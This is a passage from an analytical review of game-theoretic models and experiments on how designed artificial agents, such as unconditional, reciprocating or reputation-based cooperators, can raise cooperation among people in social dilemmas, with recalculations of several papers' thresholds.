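A second experiment suggests a similar value. In *Do people imitate when making decisions?* (Grujić and Lenaerts, 2020), 144 people played 50 rounds on the same kind of grid, and only some of them saw what their neighbours earned. Those who did reacted more than twice as strongly to differences in earnings. A rough conversion of the paper's regression gives an intensity of about 1 when earnings were visible and 0.4 when they weren't. In the regression, seeing earnings also made people somewhat less cooperative, though overall cooperation levels didn't differ significantly. Because unconditional cooperators earn less than the defectors around them, a designer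 may do better if earnings are hidden.

Masuda defends weak selection by citing Traulsen and colleagues' finding that people often fail to copy the best earner. He argues that w = 0.1 may not be unrealistically low, and that w = 1/3 would still produce much cooperation. His formula gives 73% cooperation among ordinary agents at w = 1/3 with a designed share of 9% and T = 1.5. But the measured value of β makes switching to defection about 1.6 times as easy as switching to cooperation, compared with 1.05 times at w = 0.1. On this evidence, w = 0.1 is too weak, and β = 10 is far too strong.

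At the measured selection intensity, a designed share of 9% would lead about 16% of ordinary agents to cooperate in this dilemma, and full cooperation would require a share of about 38%. These figures count against Han and colleagues' statement that, according to existing models, a small fraction of unconditional cooperators is enough to stabilise cooperation. The study they cite is about the *optional* prisoner's dilemma, in which agents can also decline to play. In the ordinary version, a small fraction guarantees some cooperation, because universal defection is no longer a rest point, but it produces widespread cooperation only if selection is much weaker than in these experiments. The statement fits the stag hunt better, where about 7% is enough at β = 1.

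Han and colleagues add that the advantage of unconditional cooperators depends on selection intensity. They cite *Discriminatory or Samaritan* (2023), which finds that agents who help everyone promote more cooperation than those who help selectively when selection is weak, and less when it is strong.

### Influence or noise

Even an intensity of 1 may overstate the designed agents' influence, because it treats every choice that payoffs don't explain as a chance to copy someone. In the Fermi model, an agent that switches to cooperation after seeing a poorer cooperator is copying that cooperator. Some papers, including *A collective risk dilemma for tourism restrictions under the COVID-19 context*, call such a switch a mistake. The equations are the same under either name, but if the person would have switched anyway, the cooperator didn't cause the switch.

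Traulsen and colleagues checked this by looking at players whose four neighbours had all made the same choice as they had. These players had no example of the other choice to copy, yet defectors switched to cooperation 25% of the time and cooperators switched to defection 28% of the time (the second figure is based on only 45 cases). It is unclear how the paper's fit accounts for these switches, because the paper reports the same parameters for a curve that includes them and for one that leaves them out.

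A simple calculation shows how much spontaneous switching could matter. If payoffs have no effect, 9% of the population are designed cooperators, and ordinary agents always copy someone at random, all the ordinary agents end up cooperating. If ordinary agents instead flip a coin half the time and copy the other half, they switch spontaneously at a rate of 25%, and the designed agents raise cooperation among them only from 50% to 54%. Agents ignore payoffs in both cases, so an observer would see what looks like weak selection, but in the second case most of it is noise.

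Counting how often people match their most successful neighbour doesn't settle whether they are imitating. In Traulsen and colleagues' experiment, 62% of choices matched at first, but with two options, coin flips would match about half the time. *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* gives the same warning about its own figure of over 70%. *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* reports a match rate of about 75%, but defection was nearly always the most profitable choice nearby, so anyone who defected out of habit looked like an imitator.

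Cooperating neighbours have some influence on players. Traulsen and colleagues' players were most likely to cooperate when all four neighbours had just cooperated, which is when defecting would have earned them the most. But the influence looks small. In Grujić and Lenaerts's regression, each additional cooperating neighbour is associated with an increase of 2.7 percentage points in the probability of cooperating, compared with 35 points for having cooperated in the previous round. If these associations were causal, replacing a tenth of the players with unconditional cooperators would raise cooperation among the rest from about 33% to 34%. This estimate is crude because the experiment had no planted cooperators, and people may react differently to a neighbour who never defects.

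## Evolutionary models with conditional or well-placed agents

At the selection intensity measured in experiments, a small share of unconditional cooperators leads few others to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. A designer who cannot add more agents can still choose how the agents respond to others and where to place them in a network.

### Agents that mimic the players

*Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents* (Hintze and Adami, 2024) compares three policies for artificial agents in a public goods game with groups of five. In the simulation, 1,024 players each have some probability of contributing, and players who earn more pass on their probability more often. Agents replace a share ρ of each player's four partners. The agents either always contribute, contribute at a rate that the player controls, or do whatever the player does.

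For each policy, Hintze and Adami looked for the multiplication factor r at which players evolve to contribute more than half the time. Without agents, this threshold is 5, equal to the group size.

Agents that always contribute leave this threshold at 5. They raise a player's payoff by the same amount whether or not it contributes, so contributing still changes that payoff by r/5 − 1. Letting players control the agents doesn't lower the threshold either. Players evolve to make the agents contribute, which costs the players nothing, while still withholding their own money. According to Michigan State University's press release on the study, *Can AI make society less selfish?*, player control made the situation worse. In the simulations, however, the threshold stayed at 5.

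Mimicry works because a player's contribution now brings others with it. A player who puts in 1 raises the pot by 1 + 4ρ before multiplication, so contributing pays once

r > 5 / (1 + 4ρ).

The threshold falls to 3.6 when 10% of partners are agents, 2.5 at 25%, 1.67 at 50%, 1.25 at 75% and 1 at 100%, where the dilemma disappears. Mimicry lowers the threshold more in large groups. With 100 members and 10% agents, it drops from 100 to about 9.

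The model puts unconditional cooperators at a disadvantage because players inherit their behaviour only from other players, never from agents. In the models with zealots, designed agents had most of their influence by being copied.

The model's setup also favors mimics, because each game counts for only one player and all the agents in the group mimic that player without error. An agent that shares a group with four people cannot match all of them if they disagree. If it contributed their average instead, each person's contribution would raise the pot by 1.25 rather than 2, and the threshold would be 4 instead of 2.5.

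In a group of two, the public goods game becomes a donation game, and by the formula, cooperating has a higher payoff than defecting once mimics make up more than c/b of the population. A selfish first mover in the sequential game needed the same share of reciprocators for cooperation to be the better choice.

### Helping everyone or only cooperators

*Discriminatory or Samaritan* separates the two ways a designed agent can influence people. Its Samaritan agents help everyone, and people can copy them. Its Discriminatory agents help only cooperators, whom they recognise without error. People can't learn cooperation from Discriminatory agents, because these always do what their partners do, but they make cooperators richer than defectors.

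With Discriminatory agents at a share p, a cooperator in the donation game earns pb − c more than a defector. In a very large population, cooperation therefore takes over if p is above c/b and dies out if p is below it, at any selection intensity. Samaritans produce full cooperation if their share is at least 1 − e^(−βc), which rises with selection intensity. (The paper also prints a simplified threshold that falls as selection gets stronger, which contradicts its general formula.)

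The table applies these results to the halved donation game, where b = 1.5, c = 0.5 and c/b is a third.

| Selection intensity β | Ordinary cooperators, 10% Samaritan | 10% Discriminatory | 40% Samaritan | 40% Discriminatory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 17% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 0.08% | 0% | 0.5% | 100% |

The paper's finding that Discriminatory agents do better under strong selection therefore holds only if their share exceeds c/b. At a share of 10%, they have no effect in this game, and Samaritans do at least slightly better at every selection intensity.

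The contrast is just as sharp in a small population. With 100 people, b = 2, c = 1 and β = 0.1, the paper's formulas imply that three Samaritans are enough to make people spend more time cooperating than defecting, but that it takes about a hundred Discriminatory agents to do the same.

### Strict receivers and selective proposers

In the *ultimatum game*, a proposer offers part of a sum of money to a receiver. If the receiver rejects the offer, both get nothing. *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (Song, Cimpeanu et al., 2026) adds agents to a population of 100 human proposers and 100 human receivers. The humans copy only people or agents in their own role. Proposers offer either 0.5 or 0.1 of the sum, and receivers accept either offer or only 0.5.

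Samaritan receivers, which always insist on 0.5, worked much better than Samaritan proposers, which always offer it. A proposer who makes a low offer to a Samaritan receiver gets nothing, because the receiver rejects it. Samaritan proposers give 0.5 even to receivers who would have accepted 0.1, so receivers gain no advantage by insisting on 0.5. Discriminatory proposers do reward insistence, because they offer 0.5 only to receivers who would refuse less.

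At β = 0.1, one strict receiver was enough to make both groups fair. At β = 100, Song and colleagues report that doing so took 58 strict receivers (37% of receivers and 22% of the whole population) or 8 Discriminatory proposers (7% of proposers and 4% of the population). Generous proposers failed to make both groups fair at that intensity.

The figures for β = 100 look too low, because people who follow payoffs this closely would still have no reason to leave the unfair state. With 58 strict receivers and no strict humans, a proposer earns 0.57 on average by offering 0.1 and only 0.5 by offering half. With 8 Discriminatory proposers among humans who all make low offers, a receiver earns 0.10 by accepting anything and 0.04 by insisting on half.

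Solving the paper's equations directly gives a long-run switch to fairness at about 76 strict receivers (43% of receivers) or 13 Discriminatory proposers (12% of proposers). The published figures may result from rounding errors, because the calculation involves probabilities around 10⁻²⁹⁹, close to the smallest numbers standard software can handle. With either set of figures, the switch requires far fewer Discriminatory proposers than strict receivers.

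Song and colleagues also varied the offers, the selection intensity and the number of agents. Fairness was nearly complete in about 88% of the settings with Samaritans and 50% of those with Discriminatory proposers. Many of the Samaritan settings had large numbers of agents in both roles at once, so the higher percentage doesn't show that Samaritans are more reliable.

### Agents with a preference instead of a rule

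The agents described so far follow fixed rules. In *Engineering Optimal Cooperation Levels with Prosocial Autonomous Agents in Hybrid Human-Agent Populations*, Guo, He, Shen and colleagues (2024) gave their agents social preferences and let them learn how to act in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas with simulated humans. The agents learn by the Bush–Mosteller rule, under which an agent becomes more likely to repeat an action if the result exceeds its *aspiration level* and less likely if the result falls short.

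Even a minority of such agents, with a moderate aspiration level, raised cooperation considerably among the humans. Agents that balanced their own payoff with their partner's raised it most, while purely selfish and extremely altruistic agents tended to hinder it. In well-mixed populations, cooperation increased only when imitation was weak, but on networks it increased regardless of imitation strength.

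The learning rule may explain why extreme altruism backfires. In the halved donation game, an agent that cares only about its partner's payoff values mutual cooperation at 1 and being exploited at 1.5, so being exploited satisfies it more. An agent that adds up both payoffs values mutual cooperation at 2 and being exploited at 1. If its aspiration level lies between those values, it will keep cooperating among cooperators and cooperate less among defectors. The learning rule therefore makes its behaviour partly conditional even though its preference is unconditional.

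This result comes from a single simulation model and may depend on that learning rule. An altruist that worked out its best action would cooperate in this game at any weight above 1/3. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* reports a parallel result from an experiment with 1,152 people. Language-model agents with a fair persona drew as much cooperation as human partners did, while selfish or fully cooperative agents did not.

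### Reputation and the norm behind it

A conditional agent has to know whom to help. In *indirect reciprocity*, people help according to reputation, so an agent can respond to how a stranger treated someone else. Pires and Santos (2024), in *Artificial Agents Facilitate Human Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity*, modelled a population of 100 playing donation games. After each game, an observer gives the donor a good or bad reputation, which everyone then learns. Ordinary agents always help, never help, or *discriminate*, helping only those with a good reputation. They copy whoever earns more and occasionally switch strategies at random.

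The designed agents are discriminators. Their effect depends on the social norm observers use to judge others. Under all four main norms in the study, observers approve of helping a good person and condemn refusing to, but the norms differ on how to treat a bad one.

| Norm | Helping a bad person | Refusing a bad person | Effect of a few discriminators at b/c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Standing | Good | Good | Cooperation becomes widespread |
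| Stern Judging | Bad | Good | Cooperation becomes widespread |
| Image Score | Good | Bad | Cooperation rises, then slips as their share grows |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad | Little, unless others always see them as good |

At b/c = 2, there is little cooperation under any of these norms without designed agents. Under Simple Standing and Stern Judging, a designed share of 4 to 5% is enough to change that. At b/c = 1.1, where helping barely creates any value, the required share is about 15%. (The paper prints 0.15%, which would be less than one agent.)

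These two norms let a discriminator refuse to help a defector and keep its good reputation. Under Image Score, a discriminator that refuses loses its good reputation, and other discriminators then refuse to help it. Shunning is harsher because anyone who meets someone with a bad reputation gets one too, whatever they do, so bad reputations spread. Agents that everyone always regards as good break this cycle, because anyone with a bad reputation can restore it by helping one of them.

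A permanently bad reputation has the opposite effect. A few discriminators with bad reputations still promote cooperation under the other three norms, but larger numbers reduce cooperation, partly because they refuse to help each other. The design problem therefore includes how people judge machines, which the designer may not control.

Unconditional cooperators here raised total cooperation through their own help but hardly changed cooperation among ordinary agents. However, even small numbers of unconditional defectors destroyed existing cooperation.

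The 5% figure is unlikely to hold under strong selection. Under both favourable norms, a defector regains a good reputation whenever it refuses to help someone with a bad one. In a population of mostly defectors, about half of them have a good reputation at any time, and discriminators waste help on them. If observers and agents make no errors, discriminators earn more than defectors only when they make up more than c/b of the population (50% here).

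Five designed agents in a hundred are far too few to give discriminating the higher payoff by themselves. Ordinary agents must also start discriminating, either by copying them or by chance, before it earns more than the alternatives. When Pires and Santos prevented ordinary agents from copying designed ones, the effects were weaker but followed the same pattern. No other model discussed here tests the 5% figure, which depends on the assumption that all agents agree on everyone's reputation.

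### How many agents, and how strong?

*On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems* (Fu, Chen and Christakis, 2026) treats the designer's choice as a control problem. The designer picks the share p of agents in a network and how strongly they favour cooperators, to maximise long-run cooperation among ordinary people.

Everyone in the network has k neighbours, and the agents occupy random positions. An agent gives a payoff of α_C to each cooperating neighbour and α_D to each defecting one. From time to time, an ordinary person replaces their behaviour with a neighbour's, and they are more likely to copy a neighbour who earns more. In the main model, people can copy only other people, so the agents influence them only through payoffs.

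Without agents, the network favours cooperation in the donation game if b/c is above k, because cooperators form clusters and help each other. Fu and colleagues compare two kinds of agent. *Neutral* agents give nothing to anyone. *Tit-for-tat-like* agents give b − c to cooperators and nothing to defectors. Cooperation is favoured when

b/c > 1 + (k − 1)(1 − p) with neutral agents, and

b/c > k / (1 + (k − 1)p) with tit-for-tat-like agents.

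Neutral agents help by leaving people with fewer neighbours who can exploit them. The second formula has the same form as Hintze and Adami's, with the number of neighbours, k, in place of the group size. When k is very large, the required share is c/b, as in the models of Discriminatory agents. With fewer neighbours, the required share is smaller because clustering also supports cooperation.

The paper's main example has 800 positions, k = 4, b/c = 3.5 and very weak selection. The table gives the values that the paper's formulas imply. The row for agents that always cooperate uses α_C = b − c and α_D = b.

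| Agents | Share needed for cooperation above 50% | Ordinary cooperation at p = 10% | Highest ordinary cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 42% | 42% |
| Always cooperate | No share is enough | 43% | Below 50% |
| Neutral | 17% | 47% | 56%, at p ≈ 49% |
| Tit-for-tat-like | 5% | 58% | 78%, at p ≈ 42% |

An agent that does nothing is more useful than one that always cooperates, as long as people don't copy either. Defectors gain more than cooperators from an agent that always cooperates, because they take its help and give nothing back.

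Cooperation among ordinary people peaks when agents occupy 40 to 50% of positions, at which point ordinary people are only about half of the population. Beyond that, agents separate ordinary people from each other, so cooperators cannot cluster and defectors have few cooperators to copy. When agents occupy nearly all positions, payoffs hardly matter and cooperation drifts back to 50%.

"Above 50%" is also a modest standard. When people rarely switch at random, the population is nearly always entirely cooperative or entirely defecting, so the 58% figure is the fraction of time it spends cooperating. The simulations averaged over 4 billion updates, or at least 5 million per person. Reaching the 5% threshold therefore does not guarantee that a defecting population will become cooperative within a reasonable time.

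The stronger the agents are, the fewer are needed. The threshold share is proportional to 1/(α_C − α_D + c), so in the example, doubling the reward for cooperators from 1 to 2 lowers the threshold from about 5% to 3%. Fu and colleagues note a possible trade-off between the cost of steering and its results but don't model it.

A simple calculation shows what it could look like. Suppose that each agent costs f to run for every interaction, and that the designer also pays for the rewards. The total cost of reaching the threshold is then roughly proportional to

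(f + reward) / (c + reward).

If f is above c, a few generous agents are cheaper than many weak ones. If f is below c, the cheapest solution is to use many agents that give no rewards, provided the network has room for them.

### Where to put them

All these thresholds assume random placement. On a network with hubs, the designer could place the agents where they have more neighbours than average. If people have four neighbours on average and the designed agents, 5% of the population, have sixteen each, the agents make up 20% of everyone's neighbours. A conditional agent works by changing its neighbours' payoffs, so by this count the 5% could have as much effect as 20% placed at random.

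Simulations give some support for this. In *Facilitating cooperation in human-agent hybrid populations through autonomous agents*, Guo, Shen and colleagues (2023) found that agents at hubs are influential. They found that a minority of agents can bring about full cooperation in hawk-dove and the stag hunt, but that adding more can disrupt it, which agrees with the peak in Fu and colleagues' model. Fu and colleagues tried placing language-model agents at hubs in small networks, but their formulas do not cover this, and they describe choosing positions as a difficult open problem.

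Hubs may not matter much if agents are placed at random. In *Discriminatory or Samaritan*, randomly placed agents had similar effects on a grid and on a network with hubs, and the paper leaves placement at hubs to future work. The benefit of hubs could also depend on whether people compare total or average earnings, as it did in Cardillo and Masuda's simulations.

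## Whether altruistic agents survive competition

The evolutionary models above hold the designed share fixed, however little the designed agents earn. In practice, owners can replace agents that earn too little. In the donation game with b = 3, c = 1 and a designed share of 10%, an unconditional altruist earns −0.7 per encounter and an ordinary agent earns 0.3. The gap is 1 at any designed share, because both types receive the same help but only the altruists lose 1 per encounter by giving it. Owners who compare earnings will therefore switch to ordinary agents until no cooperation is left.

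Designed agents that recognise each other and help only their own kind earn 0.2, while ordinary agents earn 0, so owners now have a reason to switch from ordinary agents to designed ones. At first there is very little cooperation, because a tenth of the population helps in a tenth of its encounters, or 1% of all choices. The advantage is also small while designed agents are rare. If checking a partner lowers a designed agent's payoff by 0.05 per encounter, designed agents earn less than ordinary agents until they make up 2.5% of the population.

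### Altruism that partners can see

In 1992, Güth and Yaari introduced a way to study this problem, now called the *indirect evolutionary approach*. Agents choose whatever their preferences favour, but their material payoffs determine which preferences spread. The satisfaction an altruist gets from helping is not a material payoff, so altruism can spread only if it changes how others treat the altruist.

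Whether it does so depends on the game. Bester and Güth (1994), in *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?*, found that the answer turns on whether choices are strategic complements or substitutes. A simple game shows why. Two agents choose efforts x and y, and the first earns

x(1 + ky − x).

If k is positive, one agent's effort makes the other's more productive, so the efforts are complements. If k is negative, they are substitutes. The table shows what an altruist with a weight of 1/3 earns in a population of selfish agents, depending on whether its partners know its weight.

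| Game | Selfish agent | Altruist, weight known | Altruist, weight hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complements (k = 0.5) | 0.4444 | 0.4463 | 0.4414 |
| Substitutes (k = −0.5) | 0.1600 | 0.1570 | 0.1589 |

When efforts are complements, the altruist works harder than a selfish agent would, and a partner who expects this works harder too. Payoffs are nearly flat around the altruist's own best choice, so it loses very little by moving slightly away from that choice, and it gains more than this from its partner's extra effort. The selfish partner gains even more, earning 0.4649, but most selfish agents meet other selfish agents and earn only 0.4444, so altruism spreads.

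In this game, altruism spreads until the weight on the partner's payoff reaches k/(2 − k), which is 1/3 at k = 0.5. When actions are strategic substitutes, the altruist holds back to spare its partner, and the partner takes advantage by doing more. At k = −0.5, the formula gives a weight of −0.2, so mild spite does better than selfishness.

In the last column, nobody can see the weight, so the partner doesn't respond to it and the altruist's generosity lowers its own payoff.

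### How much has to be visible

Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya's *Evolution of Preferences* (2007) allows for every possible preference, and for partners who see each other's preferences only some of the time. In *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations* (2018), Tu and Juang extend the model to several populations and explain the logic of the two extreme cases, where partners always or never see each other's preferences.

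If agents always see each other's preferences, an inefficient outcome cannot last, because newcomers can treat the existing population as everyone else does and get a better outcome among themselves. Economists call this a *secret handshake*. In the donation game, the newcomers defect against defectors and cooperate with each other, as the recognising agents did above.

If agents never see each other's preferences, only Nash equilibria of the material game can last. In a population that behaves in any other way, a newcomer that maximises its material payoff earns more than the others, who can't treat it differently because they don't know its preferences. In a prisoner's dilemma, the only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection.

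In Tu and Juang's prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is unstable if agents have any chance, however small, of seeing a partner's preferences. The donation game shows how this can happen. If each agent sees its partner's type with probability q, and the newcomers, a share p of the population, cooperate only when they see one of their own, they earn 2pq more per encounter than defectors. This advantage is always positive, but when p and q are both 1% it is only 0.0002, which an owner would never notice and the slightest running cost would cancel.

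Agents' glimpses of their partners' preferences also have to be accurate. Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, shows that if the signal is almost uninformative, every strict Nash equilibrium, including mutual defection, is stable, however often agents receive the signal. An equilibrium is strict if anyone who deviates from it does worse. A designer therefore gains more from a reliable signal that partners rarely see than from an unreliable one they see all the time.

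### Meeting one's own kind

Altruists can also survive when others can't observe their preferences, if they meet each other more often than by chance. In *Homo Moralis*, Alger and Weibull (2012) measure this with an *index of assortativity*, σ, the probability that a member of a very rare type meets another of the same type. Under random matching, σ = 0.

A rare cooperator among defectors in the donation game earns σb − c, and the defectors earn 0. With b = 3 and c = 1, cooperation pays if σ is above 1/3. Alger and Weibull's result is more general and identifies the preference that evolution favours. An agent with that preference maximises

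(1 − κ) × (its payoff given what its partner does) + κ × (its payoff if its partner did the same as it does),

where κ is its degree of morality. At κ = 0 the agent is selfish, and at κ = 1 it follows a version of Kant's rule to act as you would want everyone to act. The stable degree of morality is κ = σ.

The reason is that a rare newcomer meets its own kind with probability σ and an existing agent otherwise, so its average payoff is the expression above with κ = σ. If the existing agents already maximise that expression, no newcomer can earn more than they do by behaving differently.

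In games where agents choose how much to contribute, any positive σ can destabilise pure selfishness. In the donation game, σ must exceed 1/3 because agents either help fully or not at all. Alger and Weibull calculate that if children inherit their preferences from their parents, σ is 1/2 between full siblings and 1/4 between half-siblings, so only full siblings would help each other in this game. If children sometimes copy a random adult instead, even full siblings would stop helping when children copy their parents less than about 82% of the time.

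Assortment among people who aren't related can come from schools or from staying in one's home community. If business partners share a school's values, σ equals the chance of going into business with a former schoolmate. If a fraction γ of young men leave their home communities, Alger and Weibull give σ = 1 − γ for hunting teams, but the figures in their proof average to (1 − γ)². If half of the men leave, σ is then 0.25 instead of 0.5, and 0.25 is too low for cooperation in the donation game.

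A designer could create assortment by directing its agents to interact with each other. With σ = 0.4 and a designed share of 10%, a designed cooperator meets another in 46% of its encounters and earns 0.38, while an ordinary agent earns 0.18, down from 0.3 under random matching. The designed agents now survive, but because they interact more with each other, they give less help to the ordinary agents they were meant to influence. At σ = 1, the two groups never meet.

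In Peysakhovich and Lerer's stag hunt, a moral agent with κ above 2/3 will also hunt alone, because it gives enough weight to what would happen if its partner hunted too. No altruism weight makes an agent do this, because hunting alone helps nobody. The moral agent loses 2 per encounter when it hunts among gatherers, and it survives only if σ is also above 2/3.

### Altruism that starts from nothing

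Salahshour and Couzin (2025), in *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas*, simulated 10,000 agents who know each other's altruism weights. Each pair plays an equilibrium of a subjective game, in which each agent's payoff includes the other's payoff multiplied by the agent's altruism weight. Agents with higher material payoffs have more offspring, who inherit their weight, except for one in a thousand who gets a random weight. Every run starts without designed altruists, so altruism has to spread from about ten mutants per generation.

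In a prisoner's dilemma model with T = 5, P = 1 and S = 0, cooperation evolves only if R is above 4, the threshold above which cooperation is a strategic complement. At R = 4.5, agents who place a weight below 0.11 on the other player's payoff always defect, and those with a weight above 0.25 always cooperate. Agents with weights in between cooperate conditionally. They earn the same as defectors when they meet a defector and more when they meet each other, so they can spread from a tiny share of the population.

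No type wins permanently. Conditional cooperators sometimes fail to coordinate with each other, so unconditional cooperators, who never have this problem, gradually replace them. Defectors then exploit the unconditional cooperators, conditional cooperators recover, and the cycle starts again. If a designer released agents with a fixed weight into such a population, the agents' success would rise and fall as the mix of types changed.

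Visible altruism doesn't help in the donation game. No weight on a partner's payoff makes an agent cooperate conditionally, so altruists are easy to exploit. The secret handshake requires an agent that prefers to match its partner's choice, which is a different preference from altruism.

Altruists survive much more easily in the stag hunt. With R = 3, T = 2, P = 1 and S = 0, an agent with a weight above 1 always hunts. A selfish partner who can see this does best to hunt too, and both earn 3. Two selfish agents, who randomise in this model, earn 1.5 on average, so even a single altruist earns more than the rest of the population. In an anonymous stag hunt, altruists earn less than selfish agents until enough others hunt.

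In the hawk-dove game, altruism evolves even though choices are substitutes, which appears to contradict Bester and Güth. With R = 3, T = 5, S = 1 and P = 0, the weight settles near 1, just high enough for agents always to cooperate. This result comes from the assumption that pairs randomise, which in this game makes agents cooperate more with a more altruistic partner. When Salahshour and Couzin instead let pairs settle on one cooperator and one defector, the population evolved to consist of agents that do the opposite of their partner. I would not base a design on the randomising version, since real pairs have no obvious reason to randomise in this way.

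### Early adopters in an energy market

*Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets* (Perera, de Nijs and Garcia, 2026) studies households whose software decides when to run their appliances. In the simplest version, two households prefer the same time slot. Each pays 1 if both use it, but if one moves, that household pays 1.5 and the other pays nothing. Each household always pays less by staying, but taking turns moving would cut the average cost to 0.75.

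When each round had a 51% chance of leading to another, simulated learners mostly ended up never moving. Perera and colleagues then added a bonus to the reward from which the agents learn. An agent receives it after giving up its own best schedule, if its costs and everyone else's are below their recent averages. The agent needs only total demand and prices. With the bonus, one side learned to start by moving and the other by staying, and they took turns from then on. The bonus exists only in the learning process, so nobody has to pay for it and it doesn't reduce the owner's electricity bill.

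If only one side adopts the bonus, its agents are more likely to move first. Perera and colleagues conclude that adopters still do better than they would if nobody cooperated, although non-adopters gain more when relationships are short. In their payoffs, each household pays 1 per round if they never take turns. At a 51% chance of another round, the household that moves first pays 0.993 per round on average and the other pays 0.507, so the adopter saves less than 1% and the non-adopter 49%. At 95%, they pay 0.77 and 0.73. Below 50%, moving first costs more than never taking turns (1.15 at a 30% chance), so an adopter that keeps moving first is worse off.

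This gives owners a reason to let somebody else adopt. An owner facing a non-adopter loses slightly less by adopting, but an owner facing an adopter loses less by not adopting (0.507 instead of 0.75). Adoption is therefore itself a hawk-dove game. If adopters always move first against non-adopters, and non-adopters never take turns with each other, adoption stops at about 3% of households when the chance of another round is 51%, and at 57% when it is 75%. Perera and colleagues simulated one population made up entirely of adopters and another entirely of non-adopters, so their study doesn't show what a small minority of adopters would achieve.

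### Paying to keep them

A designer might try to counter selection by paying owners to keep their altruistic agents. In the donation game, a payment of 1 per encounter brings an altruist level with an ordinary agent. The population can afford this at a designed share of 10%, where taking 0.1 from each ordinary agent funds 0.9 per altruist and leaves everyone with 0.2, compared with 0 if there were no altruists. But an ordinary agent receives the altruists' help whether or not it pays, so raising the money voluntarily is another public goods game.

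The bill also depends on who can claim. If only the designer's own agents qualify, it stays at about 0.1 per member of the population. If anyone who cooperates can claim slightly more than 1, every owner switches to cooperation and the bill rises tenfold. Everyone then cooperates, but only because the designer has changed everyone's incentives, which we assumed the designer could not do.

Subsidies make more sense when they can end. In the stag hunt with payoffs (6, 0, 3, 1), when hunters make up 10% of the population, a designed hunter earns 0.6 less than a gatherer and would need a subsidy of that size for as long as everyone else gathers. Above 25%, hunters earn more than gatherers, so the designer has to pay only until the others start hunting. In hawk-dove, designed cooperators need no subsidy as long as ordinary agents fully offset their cooperation, because everyone then earns the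 same.

A large owner may not need a subsidy even in the donation game. If one company owns a fraction f of all agents, each act of help costs it 1 and returns 3f on average, so making its agents altruistic raises their total earnings if it owns more than a third of the population. But its rivals gain more. At f = 40%, the company's agents earn 0.2 each and everyone else's earn 1.2. If companies grow in proportion to what their agents earn, the altruistic company's share of the population would shrink.

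Any subsidy also gives owners an incentive to claim it for an agent that only looks altruistic. When 10% of agents are designed to be altruistic, such an agent would earn 1.3 per encounter, compared with 0.3 for a real altruist.

### Badges and source code

The altruists that recognise each other have the same weakness. Suppose they do so by a badge, such as a phrase or a maker's name. The first selfish agent to copy the badge earns 0.3 while the altruists earn about 0.2, because it receives their help and gives none. Other owners will copy that agent, and the badge will soon no longer distinguish altruists from selfish agents.

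A test that catches most impostors can be enough if altruists are common. When designed altruists make up 10% of the population, they earn more than ordinary agents as long as an ordinary agent's chance of passing as an altruist is below 17%. When they make up 1%, that chance has to be below 2%. The test therefore has to be most reliable when altruists are new and few. A record of past help is harder to copy than a badge because an agent can only build a record by helping others. But an agent with a good record can still defect when it expects no further encounters.

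Unlike people, two programs could show each other their code and cooperate only if it matches. An impostor could pass this test only by running the same code, in which case it would cooperate too. But if one of two matching altruists received even a harmless update, they would stop cooperating. The test also works only if the code each program shows is the code that makes its decisions.

To judge whether an agent built on a language model is altruistic, a partner would have to inspect the model, its instructions and any other software that can override its choice. The instructions matter because two owners can run the same model with different ones, and measured preferences can change with the prompt. The partner would also have to be sure that the owner won't change the instructions or software before the agent acts. Even then, the partner would have to predict behaviour from tests, because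 nobody can yet reliably read an altruism weight from a model's parameters.

Inspection protects conditional cooperators, but it also lets a selfish partner identify agents that will help it however it behaves. It would remove most of the influence that tit-for-tat players have in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, because that influence depends on other players being unable to identify them.

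## Experiments with human groups

Selfish agents in the models cooperate only when it benefits them. Many people also cooperate when it leaves them somewhat worse off, if they expect others to cooperate, so a planted cooperator might influence them even in games where selfish agents would ignore it. Researchers have tested this by placing scripted players or computers among human participants and, in one long experiment, by observing how others behaved around participants who kept cooperating by choice.

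### A known chance of meeting tit-for-tat

*Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Andreoni and Miller, 1993) directly tested Kreps and colleagues' theory of cooperation with rare tit-for-tat players. Each participant made 200 choices. One group of 14, the Partners, played 20 games of ten rounds, with a new partner for each game. Another group, the Strangers, changed partners after every choice. Two further groups played like the Partners, but with a known chance of facing a computer that played tit-for-tat, 50% in one group and 0.1% in the other.

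Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) summarise the results in *Online Appendix for Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*. Cooperation was highest in the 50% group and lowest among the Strangers. The 0.1% group didn't differ significantly from the Partners, who had no computers. By the end of the session, more than 60% of participants in every group except the Strangers cooperated in the first round, and fewer than 10% did so in the last round.

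The ranking fits the theory, but it doesn't show that the computers made people more cooperative with each other. In the first round, when nobody had evidence about their partner, the Partners cooperated more than the 50% group. The 50% group moved ahead only in later rounds, when half of its members could have been playing against a computer that never defected first. Its lead may therefore come largely from games with the computer.

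The two probabilities of meeting the computer, 50% and 0.1%, also gave participants very different incentives. With payoffs scaled so that mutual cooperation is worth 1 and mutual defection 0, a lone defector got 2.67 and a lone cooperator −1.33. A selfish participant who expected every human partner to defect throughout could cooperate until the last round, stopping early if the partner defected. This would earn 11.67 against the computer and −1.33 against a human, while always defecting would earn 2.67 and 0. Cooperating is therefore better if the chance of meeting the computer exceeds about 13%. At 50%, participants had a reason to cooperate whatever they thought of each other, but at 0.1% the computers gave them almost no reason to.

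The Partners probably cooperated without any computers because they already expected to meet cooperative people. Andreoni and Miller found that some Strangers kept cooperating through all 200 choices, although they could not build a reputation, and concluded that the population contained a significant number of altruists. Agents that a designer adds to a human group therefore join cooperators who are already there.

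### Cooperators who held out for a month

Those cooperators might stop cooperating after enough bad experiences. In an earlier experiment by Selten and Stoecker, which Embrey and colleagues review, the round in which players intended to start defecting moved earlier, from 9.2 in the 13th ten-round game to 7.4 in the 25th. If this trend continued, cooperation would disappear.

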